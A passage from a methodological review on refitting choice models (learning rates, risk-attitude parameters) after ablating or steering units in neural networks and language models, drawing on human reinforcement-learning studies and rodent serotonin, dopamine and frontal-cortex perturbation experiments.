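Kentaro Katahira demonstrated this effect in simulations in 2018. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, then tested a hybrid model with both mechanisms: separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes, and a choice trace. The trace is a running record of how often the learner has recently picked each option, and it enters the choice rule with its own weight φ. In their simulations, the two mechanisms could be distinguished by fitting the hybrid model, whereas fitting a model with only one mechanism gave false evidence for it when the other had produced the choices. They then fitted the choices of 143 people per condition. People seemed to learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones when the model had no trace, but the difference disappeared when the trace was included. A term for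 only the last choice was not enough to remove it.

Sugawara and Katahira also re-analysed two older datasets. The first came from *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, which had 20 people per condition. The asymmetry disappeared when people saw only the outcome of their own choice, but a smaller asymmetry remained when they also saw what the other option would have paid. The original study had included a recovery check with 100 simulated experiments, but the check was for fitting errors and could not have revealed a missing repetition term. In the second dataset, the slot-machine data of Niv and colleagues, the asymmetry remained, perhaps because the forced trials weakened the effect of past choices.

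*Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) pooled nine experiments with 363 people. The asymmetry shrank when the choice trace was added, but remained significant overall and in most of the experiments. But in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran simulated learners with equal learning rates and a realistic habit of repetition, matched to the participants in ten experiments. Fitting the hybrid model to the simulated choices produced a spurious asymmetry in nearly all of the experiments.

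Here the fitted model included the true model as a special case, so the error came from estimation. Most of these studies used priors, which are assumptions about plausible parameter values that pull the estimates toward those values. The usual prior on φ pulled it toward zero, and the fitted learning rates then accounted for the repetition that φ no longer explained. The false asymmetry was smaller without priors, but in one common task it still took about 7,000 trials to disappear, compared with about 100,000 with priors, while the experiments had only 200 to 400 trials.

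Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore tested the fitted asymmetries against simulated ones instead of using the usual test against zero. They fitted each person's choices with equal learning rates and a repetition term, simulated 1,001 datasets from the result, and fitted the hybrid model to every one. Any asymmetry in these fits arises even though the simulated learning rates are equal. Against this baseline, the difference between the learning rates was still significant in five of the ten experiments and in the ten combined. So the effect in people is probably real, though less widespread than the original analyses suggested.

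For networks, the estimation problem is easier to solve than misspecification, because running 7,000 trials on a small recurrent network takes little time. More trials don't correct a misspecified model. If a perturbation makes a network repeat its previous choices more often, a model without a repetition term will fit a lower α⁻, and a larger sample will only make that false result more statistically significant. The experimenter might then wrongly conclude that the perturbed unit controls learning from losses.

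### Whether a parameter carries over to another task

A real shift in one task can be absent in another. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in a single session and fitted each task with its best model. The average learning rates for positive outcomes in the three tasks were 0.07, 0.22 and 0.77. Differences between tasks accounted for more of the variation than differences between people.

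People's relative standing was somewhat more consistent across tasks. Those whose positive learning rate was high in the middle task tended to have a high one in each of the other two, but the correlation between those two was not significant. The negative learning rate was not consistent at all. In the two tasks that measured it, it followed opposite curves with age, and people's values in one task were slightly negatively related to their values in the other.

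Noisy estimates could have produced such a result, so Eckstein and colleagues simulated agents that each used the same parameters in all three tasks, and analyzed them the same way. The agents' fitted parameters did correlate across tasks, and in most comparisons the human correlations were significantly lower. The models also differed between tasks, and one of them included working memory, so these differences may explain part of the gap. The meta-analysis *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* found a similar problem in clinical research, where every parameter's values depended on which study they came from.

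Perturbing a unit may lower the fitted learning rate α in one bandit task but have a different effect in a bandit with different payoffs. The perturbation can also change the rewards the network learns from, since a network that chooses worse receives fewer rewards and may adjust its learning as it would in a poorer environment. To check for this, an experimenter can feed the perturbed network's choices and rewards to the intact network and compare the probabilities that the two networks assign to each next choice.

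### Four ways to refit

The simplest procedure is to fit all parameters separately in each condition. This requires no assumption about which parameter changed, but every estimate includes the full uncertainty from trade-offs between parameters, and each comparison combines the errors of two fits.

Freeing one parameter at a time, as one mouse study did, gives much tighter estimates, but they can be wrong. Suppose a perturbation cuts β from 5 to 2 and leaves α at 0.3. After one reward the signal is 0.6 (2 × 0.3). A fit that holds β at 5 can match this only with α = 0.12, so the learning rate would appear to have fallen by more than half. A fit that frees only β would match the later choices better, so comparing the two fits would favour β. But this comparison can only pick the best single parameter, so it would miss a smaller change in a second one.

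A joint model fits both conditions together and gives each parameter its own condition effect:

logit(α) = a₀ + a₁x

ln(β) = b₀ + b₁x

Here x is 0 for the intact network and 1 for the perturbed one, so a₁ and b₁ are the shifts. The logit and the logarithm keep α between 0 and 1 and β above 0. With a single network and no priors, the estimates are the same as those from separate fits. The model is more useful with several trained networks, because each can have its own a₀ and b₀ while the model estimates the average shift and how much it varies. The fit also shows whether the errors in a₁ and b₁ are correlated. Priors need care because one that pulls b₁ toward zero makes β look unchanged, which is half of what the experimenter hopes to prove.

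Model comparison before and after the perturbation tests whether one equation still describes the network. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted many kinds of utility function to the gambles that six language models chose. The best kind of function differed between models, and it predicted 94% of new choices for one model but only 60% for another. They warn against interpreting the parameters before checking the fit. If steering lowered a network's figure from 94% to 60%, a change in its ρ would mean very little. Random choices can also produce a low figure, so the experimenter should compare it with the accuracy that the fitted model achieves on its own simulated choices.

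The model comparison needs a recovery check too. *Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning* simulated 150 participants from each of four models, fitted all four to every dataset and counted how often the model that generated the data was selected. For some plausible models, the likelihood is impractical to calculate, for example when the agent switches between hidden rules. *Latent Variable Sequence Identification for Cognitive Models with Neural Network Estimators* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2024) handles these models by training a separate network on simulated choices to infer the hidden quantities. In a perturbation study, the simulations would have to cover the unusual behaviour that the perturbation might cause.

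Refitting by condition already works on language models at a coarser level than individual units. In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted the same choice models with the language models' reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning increased directed exploration, the tendency to try options because they are uncertain. It raised directed exploration to human levels in a two-armed bandit with fixed payoffs but not in a four-armed one with drifting payoffs, so using only the first task would have led them to overestimate the effect of reasoning.

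### Showing that a parameter did not change

Claiming that the units control only one parameter requires evidence that the others did not change. A non-significant difference is not enough, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real change in β.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the parameter changed by enough to matter, and looks for evidence against it. The experimenter first sets a margin, the largest change that is too small to matter. For β = 5, the margin might be 0.5 in either direction, a change that shifts the probability of choosing an option worth 0.2 more by about two percentage points. The experimenter then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely inside the margin, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. If β falls by 0.1 with an interval from −0.3 to 0.1, the experimenter can call it unchanged. If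 the estimate is the same but the interval runs from −0.9 to 0.7, the result is inconclusive.

The claim that nothing else in the model moved requires every other parameter to pass its test. This needs no correction for multiple tests, but it takes a lot of data. If five parameters each have an independent 90% chance of passing, all five pass only 59% of the time.

### A recommended procedure

1. Simulate the experiment before running it. Generate choices with α changed by the smallest amount of interest, and other sets with only β or choice repetition changed. Increase the number of trials, or change the task, until the refit tells these cases apart.
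2. Write down the behavioural models to compare, the predicted shift and the equivalence margins.
3. Give both versions of the network the same reward schedules or gambles, in many independent runs. If the candidate came from a search, test it on new runs, because screening 48 units at the 5% level yields two or three false positives on average.
4. Check in each condition that the chosen model predicts held-out choices about as well as it predicts its own simulated ones. If it fails in the perturbed network, don't interpret the parameters.
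5. Fit the joint model with a condition effect on every parameter, and report an interval for each. Resample whole runs to calculate the intervals, since choices within a run depend on one another. Resample networks as well if the claim goes beyond a single one.
6. Repeat the recovery study at the perturbed estimates, with the number of trials actually collected. A design that recovers α well at β = 5 may fail at β = 0.5.
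7. Adapt the test by Vidal-Perez and colleagues to the target parameter. Fit the perturbed choices with α held at its intact value and everything else free, simulate about 1,000 datasets from that fit, and refit the full model to each. The observed shift in α should exceed nearly all the shifts in these simulations. Use no priors that shrink the estimates, because the original test gave false positives with them.
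8. Run the equivalence tests on the remaining parameters. Where recovery failed in step 6, report the parameter as undetermined, even if its estimate hardly moved.

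## Ways of perturbing a unit and their side effects

A careful refit shows whether α or ρ shifted after a perturbation, but interpreting the shift also requires knowing what the perturbation did inside the network. Zeroing a unit and steering along a direction test different things, and both can disturb parts of the network unrelated to the target parameter.

### The operations

In the table, h is the list of activations at one point in the network, hᵢ is the activity of neuron i, and v is a direction of length 1. The dot product v·h measures how far the activations extend along v. The steering strength c is unrelated to Prelec's parameter.

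| Intervention | Operation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | hᵢ ← 0 | Does the network need the unit? |
| Mean ablation | hᵢ ← average of hᵢ | Does it need the unit's activity to vary? |
| Resample ablation | hᵢ ← hᵢ from another input, chosen at random | Does it need the activity to match the current input? |
| Clamping | hᵢ ← k | Can the unit set the parameter? |
| Steering | h ← h + c·v | Can the direction shift the parameter? |
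| Removal by projection | h ← h − (v·h)v | Does the network need anything along the direction? |
| Swap from run A into run B | h_B ← h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v | Does the direction carry the parameter's value? |

Zero ablation is based on the assumption that a unit's signal is absent when its activity is zero. This is reasonable for a unit that is usually silent, but a unit whose activity stays between 2 and 4 gives later layers a steady input of about 3, and zeroing it removes that input along with the variation around it. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) tested whether agents that control robot arms use their memory by holding the recurrent state constant, in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*. They recommend using the state's average as the constant, because the network may have come to rely on a fixed offset.

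Mean ablation keeps the offset but can miss a unit that does control α. If a unit's activity is always 0.3 and this fixes α at 0.3, replacing the activity with its average changes nothing. The experimenter therefore needs conditions in which α differs. Suppose α equals the unit's activity, which is 0.15 when payoffs are stable and 0.5 when they are volatile. With equal numbers of both kinds of trial, mean ablation holds the unit at 0.325, so α should rise in the stable stretches and fall in the volatile ones. A single fit to all the trials might not show either change. Mean ablation also fails on the gates of the hand-built bandit network, for much the same reason that clamping both gates fails.

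Resample ablation keeps the unit within its usual range, but the resampled value may be inconsistent with the rest of the network's state. Drawing a new value on every trial also adds noise, which could lower the fitted β. Using one value for the whole run avoids this noise.

The volatility example also shows how clamping differs from steering. Clamping the unit at 0.6 makes α 0.6 everywhere, whereas steering it by 0.1 gives an α of 0.25 in stable stretches and 0.6 in volatile ones, so the network still adapts. However, steering relies on the same shift having a similar effect in every state.

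Removal by projection sets v·h to zero for every input, so it has the same offset problem as zero ablation. Restoring the average value m of v·h corrects this: h ← h − (v·h − m)v. For a sparse-autoencoder feature, projection removes more than ablation does. The autoencoder represents h as a sum of features, each with an activity z and a direction d, plus a constant and an unexplained remainder. Zeroing a feature subtracts z·d, which changes nothing when the feature is inactive. Projecting out d also removes whatever the other terms contribute along d.

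A swap allows the most precise prediction. If the donor run has α = 0.15 and the recipient run has α = 0.5, swapping a direction that carries the whole value should change the recipient's α to 0.15. This assumes that both runs represent α the same way. Two runs of one network usually do, but separately trained agents may represent it with different units, so a swap between them needs a tested mapping between their activations. The experimenter also has to leave the recipient's learned values V unchanged, so they can't copy the whole recurrent state.

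### Choosing a candidate

Most searches begin with an observational score, such as the correlation between a unit's activity and α, the difference in its average activity between high-α and low-α runs, or its weight in a linear probe. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that such scores do not in general determine what an intervention will do. Normal runs show how the output responds only along the directions in which the activations vary, so two networks can behave identically on all of those runs and still respond differently when an experimenter pushes the activations in a new direction. In one of the paper's examples, two units always have the same activity and the output depends only on the second. Regressing the output on the first unit gives a coefficient of 1, but steering that unit has no effect.

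Guo and colleagues then tested four language models with sparse autoencoders on tasks such as recalling capital cities and simple arithmetic. They compared the change implied by a linear probe with the change calculated from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in its activations. Among the features one discovery method selected, the median gradient effect was only 2.8 to 4.6% of the probe's coefficient, depending on the model. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the gradient gave the correct sign for that effect in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe.

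The comparison puts the probe at some disadvantage. The probe used only the last position in the text, so it predicted no change for features active only at earlier positions, and Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong. But probes that averaged over all positions still overstated the effects. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability, while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403.

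Correlation is therefore a quick way to shorten the list of candidates, and the gradient is better for ranking them. For α, the experimenter could take the gradient of the log-odds ratio that equals 2 − α in a Rescorla–Wagner learner. Guo and colleagues studied only the probabilities of given answers, so their success rates may not carry over to a fitted parameter. The gradient also describes only small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's highest observed activation, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features.

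### Activations the network never produces by itself

A combination of neuron activities can be abnormal even when each one is normal on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with two neurons whose joint activity never leaves a circle. If the circle has radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible states. Copying the first neuron's activity from the first state into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They also measured how far three common methods, including sparse-autoencoder reconstruction, shift activations from normal.

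Such a shift e is harmless when later layers ignore it, for example when the next layer's weight matrix W gives We = 0, so that W(h + e) = Wh. Shifts are dangerous when they activate a pathway that is inactive in normal runs. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network that gives inputs of class A a positive score and inputs of class B a score of zero. Adding the average difference between the classes to one B input raises its score to 0.5, the same as for some real A inputs, but the whole score comes from a hidden neuron that is inactive for every natural input. They also show that an edit can leave the output unchanged in one context and alter it in another, so a perturbation that appears to have no side effects in one bandit task may have them in the next.

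A search for the most effective direction can find such a pathway. The following example applies an argument from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) to learning rates. Suppose the activation along one direction is +1 in fast-learning runs and −1 in slow-learning runs, but doesn't affect any later layer. Activation along a second direction could raise α, but it is 0 in every run. Swapping the activation along either direction between runs therefore leaves α unchanged. Let v point halfway between the two directions. A swap along v from a fast run into a slow run changes the slow run's activations from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This activates the normally inactive second direction and raises α, which wrongly suggests that v carried the learning rate in the original runs.

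Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a language-model layer that, according to earlier work, contributes almost nothing to the task. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that intuitive and desirable explanations also meet this definition of an illusion. They attribute the reported cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The disagreement is partly about interpretation, because the same mathematics also describes two directions that both carry the variable and normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this reading but think it implausible that so many layers contain such pairs.

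Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured the problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not change the models' answers. Switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. Liu and Chen then used gradient descent to find a direction that would switch a pronoun between "he" and "she". When the planted pathways visibly affected individual neurons, 81 to 100% of the successful swaps relied mainly on those pathways. For subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from under 1% to 76%.

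Checking whether the edited activations looked normal did not help, because by two common distance measures the misleading successes on the pronoun task were closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen got better results by holding later neurons within their ranges from normal runs with the same answer and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. In GPT-2, penalizing unusual downstream activity during the pronoun search cut the share that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

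In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended strongly on out-of-range neurons. The check detected 80 to 94% of misleading successes when the planted pathway was visible in individual neurons, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of activities was unusual, so the low figure is reassuring only about pathways visible in individual neurons. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. On subject–verb agreement, 49 of its 154 successes then depended on out-of-range activity.

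An experimenter may accept an unnatural pathway when claiming only that steering along v can change α, but such a pathway would refute the stronger claim that the network itself uses v to set α.

### Directions that affect several behaviours

A perturbation can have off-target effects even if all activations stay normal. Suppose later layers compute one quantity as w₁·h and another as w₂·h, where h is the vector of activations. Steering by adding cv to h changes the first by c(w₁·v) and the second by c(w₂·v). If w₁·v is 0.8 and w₂·v is 0.2, the second quantity always moves a quarter as far as the first, so lowering c doesn't make the intervention more specific. In this linear case, removing the component of v along w₂ would leave the second quantity unchanged.

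Side effects are less orderly in whole language models. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured them in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered each model along directions for about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness or taking the initiative, at five strengths that did not produce degenerate text. Another language model then scored the resulting texts for 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. Between 33 and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points.

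Similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. One reason is that the effects are often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A similarity score is the same whichever of the two is steered, so it can't predict both results. The remedy above, choosing a direction at right angles to the one for β, therefore doesn't guarantee that β will stay unchanged.

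About 64% of the variation in side effects followed a single pattern, which ran roughly from elaborate to terse answers. A direction meant to increase risk aversion could therefore also change how long a language model deliberates, which might shift ρ for reasons unrelated to any risk-attitude unit. Recording answer length would help detect this, though length accounted for at most 19% of the effects that Ong and colleagues measured.

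### Reconstruction error and general damage

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs h only approximately, so if the experimenter edits a feature and passes the autoencoder's output back to the network, the network loses the part of h that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Guo and colleagues avoid this by adding only the edit to h. For example, to change a feature's activity from z to k, the experimenter adds (k − z)d to h, which leaves the unreconstructed part intact.

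The remainder may contain information about the target that editing the features cannot change. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) describes two checks. The first replaces the activations with their reconstruction and measures how much performance drops. The second deletes the reconstruction, keeping only the average activation and the remainder, and compares the damage with that of mean ablation. If deletion does much less damage, the remainder contains useful information.

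They applied these checks to GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The autoencoders' features controlled the model less effectively than features computed from labelled examples. The autoencoders split some two-valued properties across many features and missed some weaker properties when slightly stronger ones were present. Either problem could prevent an autoencoder from providing a learning-rate feature, even if the network represents α clearly.

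Any method can cause general damage. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) zeroed blocks of neighbouring units in agents trained on three control tasks, two of which involved swinging a pole or pendulum upright. Rewards fell on average as the blocks grew, but the results varied widely. Zeroing 30% of the first layer had no effect on a pole-balancing task, and some ablations in the other tasks increased the reward.

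In one case, removing 20 of 400 units made the agent fail, and the activity of the remaining units became more strongly correlated with the agent's actions. The ablation had changed how the rest of the network worked, so the correlations recorded in the intact agent no longer applied.

### Control perturbations

The standard control for steering is to add a random vector with the same norm, which tests whether any disturbance of that size would have shifted α. This control is lenient because, in a space with 4,000 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps by only about 1.6% with any particular direction that later layers use. A stricter control uses the difference between the activations in two unrelated runs, scaled to the same norm, because the network does vary along such directions. Repeating this with 100 directions gives a distribution to compare with the candidate's effect.

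The controls for ablation should be units with activity similar to the candidate's, ideally matched on both average activity and how often they are active. Zeroing a feature changes the activations in proportion to how active it is, so almost any candidate looks important compared with a randomly chosen feature that is usually inactive. Matching doesn't ensure equal effects. In the "Turkish" example, one ablation did almost nothing even though it changed the activations four times as much as the effective one.

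With an autoencoder, the baseline should be a run that inserts the unedited reconstruction. If reconstruction alone lowers β from 5 to 4 and the edited version lowers it to 3.9, the edit accounts for only 0.1 of the drop. This baseline is unnecessary if the experimenter adds only the edit to the original activations.

Testing several doses in both directions helps to separate control from damage. If a unit sets the learning rate α, pushing it one way should raise α and pushing it the other way should lower it, with larger doses having larger effects. Damage tends to make choices worse in both directions. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which many behaviours did not respond to steering at any layer or strength, and some moved opposite to the intended direction. A single dose would not reveal such a reversal, and the effect of a very large dose may not reflect what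 happens in the network's normal range.

The experimenter can use unrelated tasks to check whether the network has lost more general abilities. A language model can answer factual questions or do arithmetic while the experimenter steers it. A small network trained only on gambles has no unrelated task, but the experimenter can include choices that should stay the same under any utility curve or probability weighting, such as a sure 100 points against a sure 50. If the perturbed network starts taking the 50, it has become worse at comparing values, and the experimenter should interpret a change in its ρ cautiously.

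### Scoring specificity

Research on factual knowledge in language models offers a way to score the intended effect and the side effects together. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity while leaving its other attributes alone. *SAEBench* (2025), which applies the test to sparse autoencoders, gives the example of copying some of Tokyo's features into the model's representation of Paris. If those features encode only the country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The Cause score measures how often the target attribute takes the new value, and the Isolate score measures how often the other attributes keep their old values. *RAVEL* combines the two in a weighted average called the Disentangle score.

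The test is demanding because Tokyo and Paris also differ in language. A swap that copied everything would give the model the wrong language and lower the Isolate score. A perturb-and-refit test can use the same design if the donor and recipient runs differ in both α and β. Suppose the recipient has α = 0.5 and β = 5, the donor has α = 0.15 and β = 3, and after the swap the recipient has α = 0.22 and β = 4.8. Cause and Isolate can then be fractions:

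Cause = (0.5 − 0.22) / (0.5 − 0.15) = 0.8

Isolate = 1 − (5 − 4.8) / (5 − 3) = 0.9

The equal-weighted average is 0.85. Reporting only the average would hide the difference between a swap that does nothing, which scores 0 for Cause and 1 for Isolate, and a swap that copies both parameters, which scores 1 for Cause and 0 for Isolate. Both average 0.5. Errors in the fitted parameters also carry over to the fractions, so the fractions need confidence intervals. They become unstable if the donor and recipient barely differ.

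Huang and colleagues got their best results in Llama2-7B by training directions to satisfy both criteria, which they take as evidence for looking beyond single neurons. Liu and Chen's warning about optimised directions still applies, because the directions are trained to produce the right behaviour, whatever pathway produces it. There may also be no direction that scores perfectly on both criteria. The forget gate of the earlier LSTM moves α and β together, so a low Isolate score would be correct for it.

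## Animal experiments that silence or stimulate neurons and refit the model

The network studies described so far measured answers, scores or rewards after an intervention, but did not refit a learning rate or risk attitude. In experiments on mice and rats, neuroscientists silence or stimulate a group of neurons, record new choices, and fit a behavioural model whose parameters can differ between perturbed and normal trials. They can't yet do this one cell at a time, but they have had to deal with many of the rival explanations that also arise in network studies.

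### Serotonin and the learning rate

Iigaya, Fonseca and colleagues (2018), in *An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards*, reanalysed a bandit experiment with eight mice. On each trial, a mouse chose between two ports. Water arrived at one port with a probability of 40% and at the other with a probability of 10%. Once water arrived at a port, it stayed there until the mouse collected it. The probabilities could switch sides without warning every 50 to 150 trials.

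Four of the mice were genetically modified so that light from an implanted fibre activated serotonin neurons in the brainstem's dorsal raphe nucleus. The other four were unmodified littermates that received the same light, to control for effects of the light itself. In each block of trials, every visit to one port triggered one second of light, and visits to the other port triggered none.

The stimulation didn't change how often the mice chose either port, so the original analysis found no effect. Iigaya and colleagues then noticed that the mice used two strategies. When a mouse started the next trial within about seven seconds, it mostly repeated a rewarded choice and abandoned an unrewarded one. After a longer pause, its choice depended on the outcomes of dozens of earlier trials.

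Their behavioural model therefore has a fast system and a slow system, which both learn on every trial. The fast system determines choices after short pauses, and the slow system determines them after long ones. The slow system is a Rescorla–Wagner learner with one learning rate for outcomes paired with stimulation and another for all other outcomes. The fitted rate was significantly higher for stimulated outcomes in the modified mice, but the two rates did not differ in their littermates.

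The timing of the stimulation helps to separate learning from choice. The light came on when the mouse entered a side port, after it had made its choice, and the effect appeared in later choices whether or not those were stimulated too. A momentary change in choice consistency would not produce this pattern. But stimulation could also have changed what the mouse learned from, by making the water seem better or by being pleasant in itself, so Iigaya and colleagues fitted three rival models:

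- Asymmetric rates: stimulation changes the learning rate by different amounts after reward and after no reward.
- Multiplied reward: stimulation multiplies the value of any water the mouse receives.
- Added reward: stimulation has a value of its own, with or without water.

The example in the table shows how the models' predictions differ. The port's value is V = 0.3, the normal learning rate is 0.1, and 30% of visits give a reward of 1. Each model is set so that a stimulated reward raises V to 0.44.

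| Effect of stimulation | V after a reward | V after no reward | Average V in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Learning rate of 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Rate of 0.2 after reward, 0.1 after none | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Reward multiplied by 1.7 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 added to every outcome | 0.44 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

Only the higher learning rate makes the mouse react more strongly to both kinds of outcome without making the stimulated port more attractive on average. With these settings, all three rivals predict a preference for the stimulated port, which the mice did not show. That evidence is indirect because the fast system, on which stimulation had no detectable effect, made many of the choices. In the formal comparison, the single higher learning rate scored best on a measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The model with asymmetric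 rates can match the winning model by setting its two rates equal, so it presumably lost because the extra rate improved the fit too little to offset the penalty.

Iigaya and colleagues also reassigned the stimulation labels to random trials and refitted the model. The difference between the learning rates disappeared, so the fitting procedure does not create it by itself. This test can't rule out an effect of always stimulating the same side, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between stimulation and side, but the littermates had the same link and showed no difference. Choices simulated from the fitted model reproduced the stronger influence of stimulated rewards on choices after long pauses.

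Another possibility is that stimulation had an off-target effect on persistence. Lottem, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *Activation of serotonin neurons promotes active persistence in a probabilistic foraging task*, found that stimulating the same brain region made mice try longer at a depleted site before giving up. The slow system in Iigaya and colleagues' model has no term for repeating choices, and leaving out such a term can distort fitted learning rates. However, a mouse that returned to the stimulated port regardless of the outcome would behave much like the model in which stimulation adds reward, and that model fitted the data worse.

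The size of the learning rates is harder to interpret. Without stimulation, the modified mice learned more slowly than their littermates, and stimulation raised their rate to about the littermates' level. Iigaya and colleagues suggest that the genetic modification or repeated stimulation may have lowered the baseline, so stimulation may have partly reversed a deficit that the method itself caused. The experiment still supports the claim that stimulation raises α in these mice. However, Iigaya and colleagues also note that the mice seem to learn on many time scales at once, so stimulation may have shifted the balance between fast and slow learning without changing either rate. The earlier network with a mixture of fast and slow gates would give the same result in a refit.

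A perturbation that only slows an animal down could also raise its fitted α per trial. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that the amount mice learn from each experience increases in proportion to the time between rewards. Slowing is unlikely to explain the serotonin result, because stimulation did not change how long the mice waited before the next trial.

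Recordings of serotonin neurons are consistent with a role in setting the learning rate. Matias, Lottem and colleagues (2017), in *Activity patterns of serotonin neurons underlying cognitive flexibility*, found that these neurons respond to both positive and negative prediction errors. A signal that sets the learning rate could respond this way, because a surprise in either direction is a reason to learn faster. *Activity in serotonergic axons in visuomotor areas of cortex* (2025) cites earlier evidence that uncertainty in the environment can also affect serotonin activity. These findings are correlations, like those between volatility and the activity of the LSTM's units.

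### Dopamine as an error signal or a learning rate

A learning update is the product of a rate and an error, so a neural signal that increases learning could be either one. Most researchers have taken brief bursts of dopamine to be the error. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) designed an experiment for which the two accounts predict opposite results.

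Thirsty mice heard a tone and received sweetened water one second after it ended, whatever they did. Over hundreds of trials they learned to lick in advance, which let them collect the water sooner. Coddington and colleagues modelled this with a recurrent network that adjusts its licking directly, without first learning how much reward to expect. In the model, errors tend to be negative on trials with early licking, because a mouse that is already prepared can hardly do better than expected, and positive on trials without it.

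Suppose the average error on trials with early licking is −0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1, so each trial changes the tendency to lick by −0.02. If extra dopamine doubles the learning rate, the change becomes −0.04 and the mouse learns to lick less. If the dopamine instead adds 0.3 to the error, the change becomes +0.01 and the mouse learns to lick more. On trials with an error of +0.2, either effect would increase licking.

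The experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons for 0.15 seconds as the water arrived, which roughly doubled the natural dopamine response. They stimulated five mice only on trials with early licking, and six others only on trials without it. Compared with unstimulated mice, the first group eventually licked less before the reward and the second group licked more. Simulations in which dopamine set the learning rate predicted both results. Four alternative simulations got the direction of the change wrong for at least one group. In these, dopamine acted as one of several kinds of error or reinforced the preceding behaviour.

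In a separate session, stimulation during the tone didn't change licking on the same trial, so it probably didn't work by immediately making the mice lick more or less, at least in this task.

The result depended on dose. When Coddington and colleagues stimulated four new mice for longer and at higher power on trials with early licking, these mice learned to lick more. The model reproduced this reversal only when the large dose shifted the error as well as the learning rate. The same neurons can therefore appear to control different quantities at different strengths of stimulation. An experimenter using only the larger dose could have concluded that dopamine was an error signal. The serotonin experiment also calls for caution, since a full second of synchronised stimulation may not resemble the neurons' normal activity.

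Coddington and colleagues compared behaviour with simulations and did not estimate a separate α for each group of mice. Their learning rate also scales updates to a licking policy, whereas α in a bandit model scales updates to values. The most useful part of the experiment is its design, which tests a predicted reversal instead of relying on model fit. A similar test on a network could perturb a unit only on trials with negative prediction errors. If the unit sets α, raising its activity should make the estimated value fall faster. If the unit instead encodes the error, and raising its activity makes the error less negative, the value should fall more slowly.

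### Utility curvature in the rat frontal cortex

Bao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The rat frontal orienting field dynamically encodes value for economic decisions*, ran the corresponding test for risk attitude. Rats chose between a lottery and a small guaranteed amount of water, called the surebet. The chance of winning the lottery was fixed for each rat, between 50 and 75%. On each trial, a sound indicated which of six possible sizes the prize would be.

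The group silenced two cortical areas: the frontal orienting field, which helps to plan movements, and the posterior parietal cortex, which previous studies had linked to the values of options. Eight rats received muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity, at most once a week, with the previous day's session as the control. In eight others, a laser silenced light-sensitive neurons in the frontal area during a random third of trials. The group silenced neurons in either one hemisphere or both.

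Silencing the frontal area made rats choose the lottery less often. With muscimol in both hemispheres, the lottery's average payoff had to exceed the surebet by 154 microlitres of water before the rats were indifferent, up from 51. The drop in lottery choices could have several causes, such as the rats valuing large prizes less or having picked up a habit of going to the surebet port.

Bao and colleagues separated these with a mixture of three agents. One is rational, meaning that it compares the lottery's expected utility with the surebet's, with an exponent ρ and some random noise σ. The other two ignore the sound: one always chooses the lottery, the other always the surebet. The probability of choosing the lottery is

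P(lottery) = ω_rational · P_rational(lottery) + ω_lottery

where each weight ω is that agent's share of control, and the three weights add up to 1. The surebet agent has no term of its own because it never chooses the lottery.

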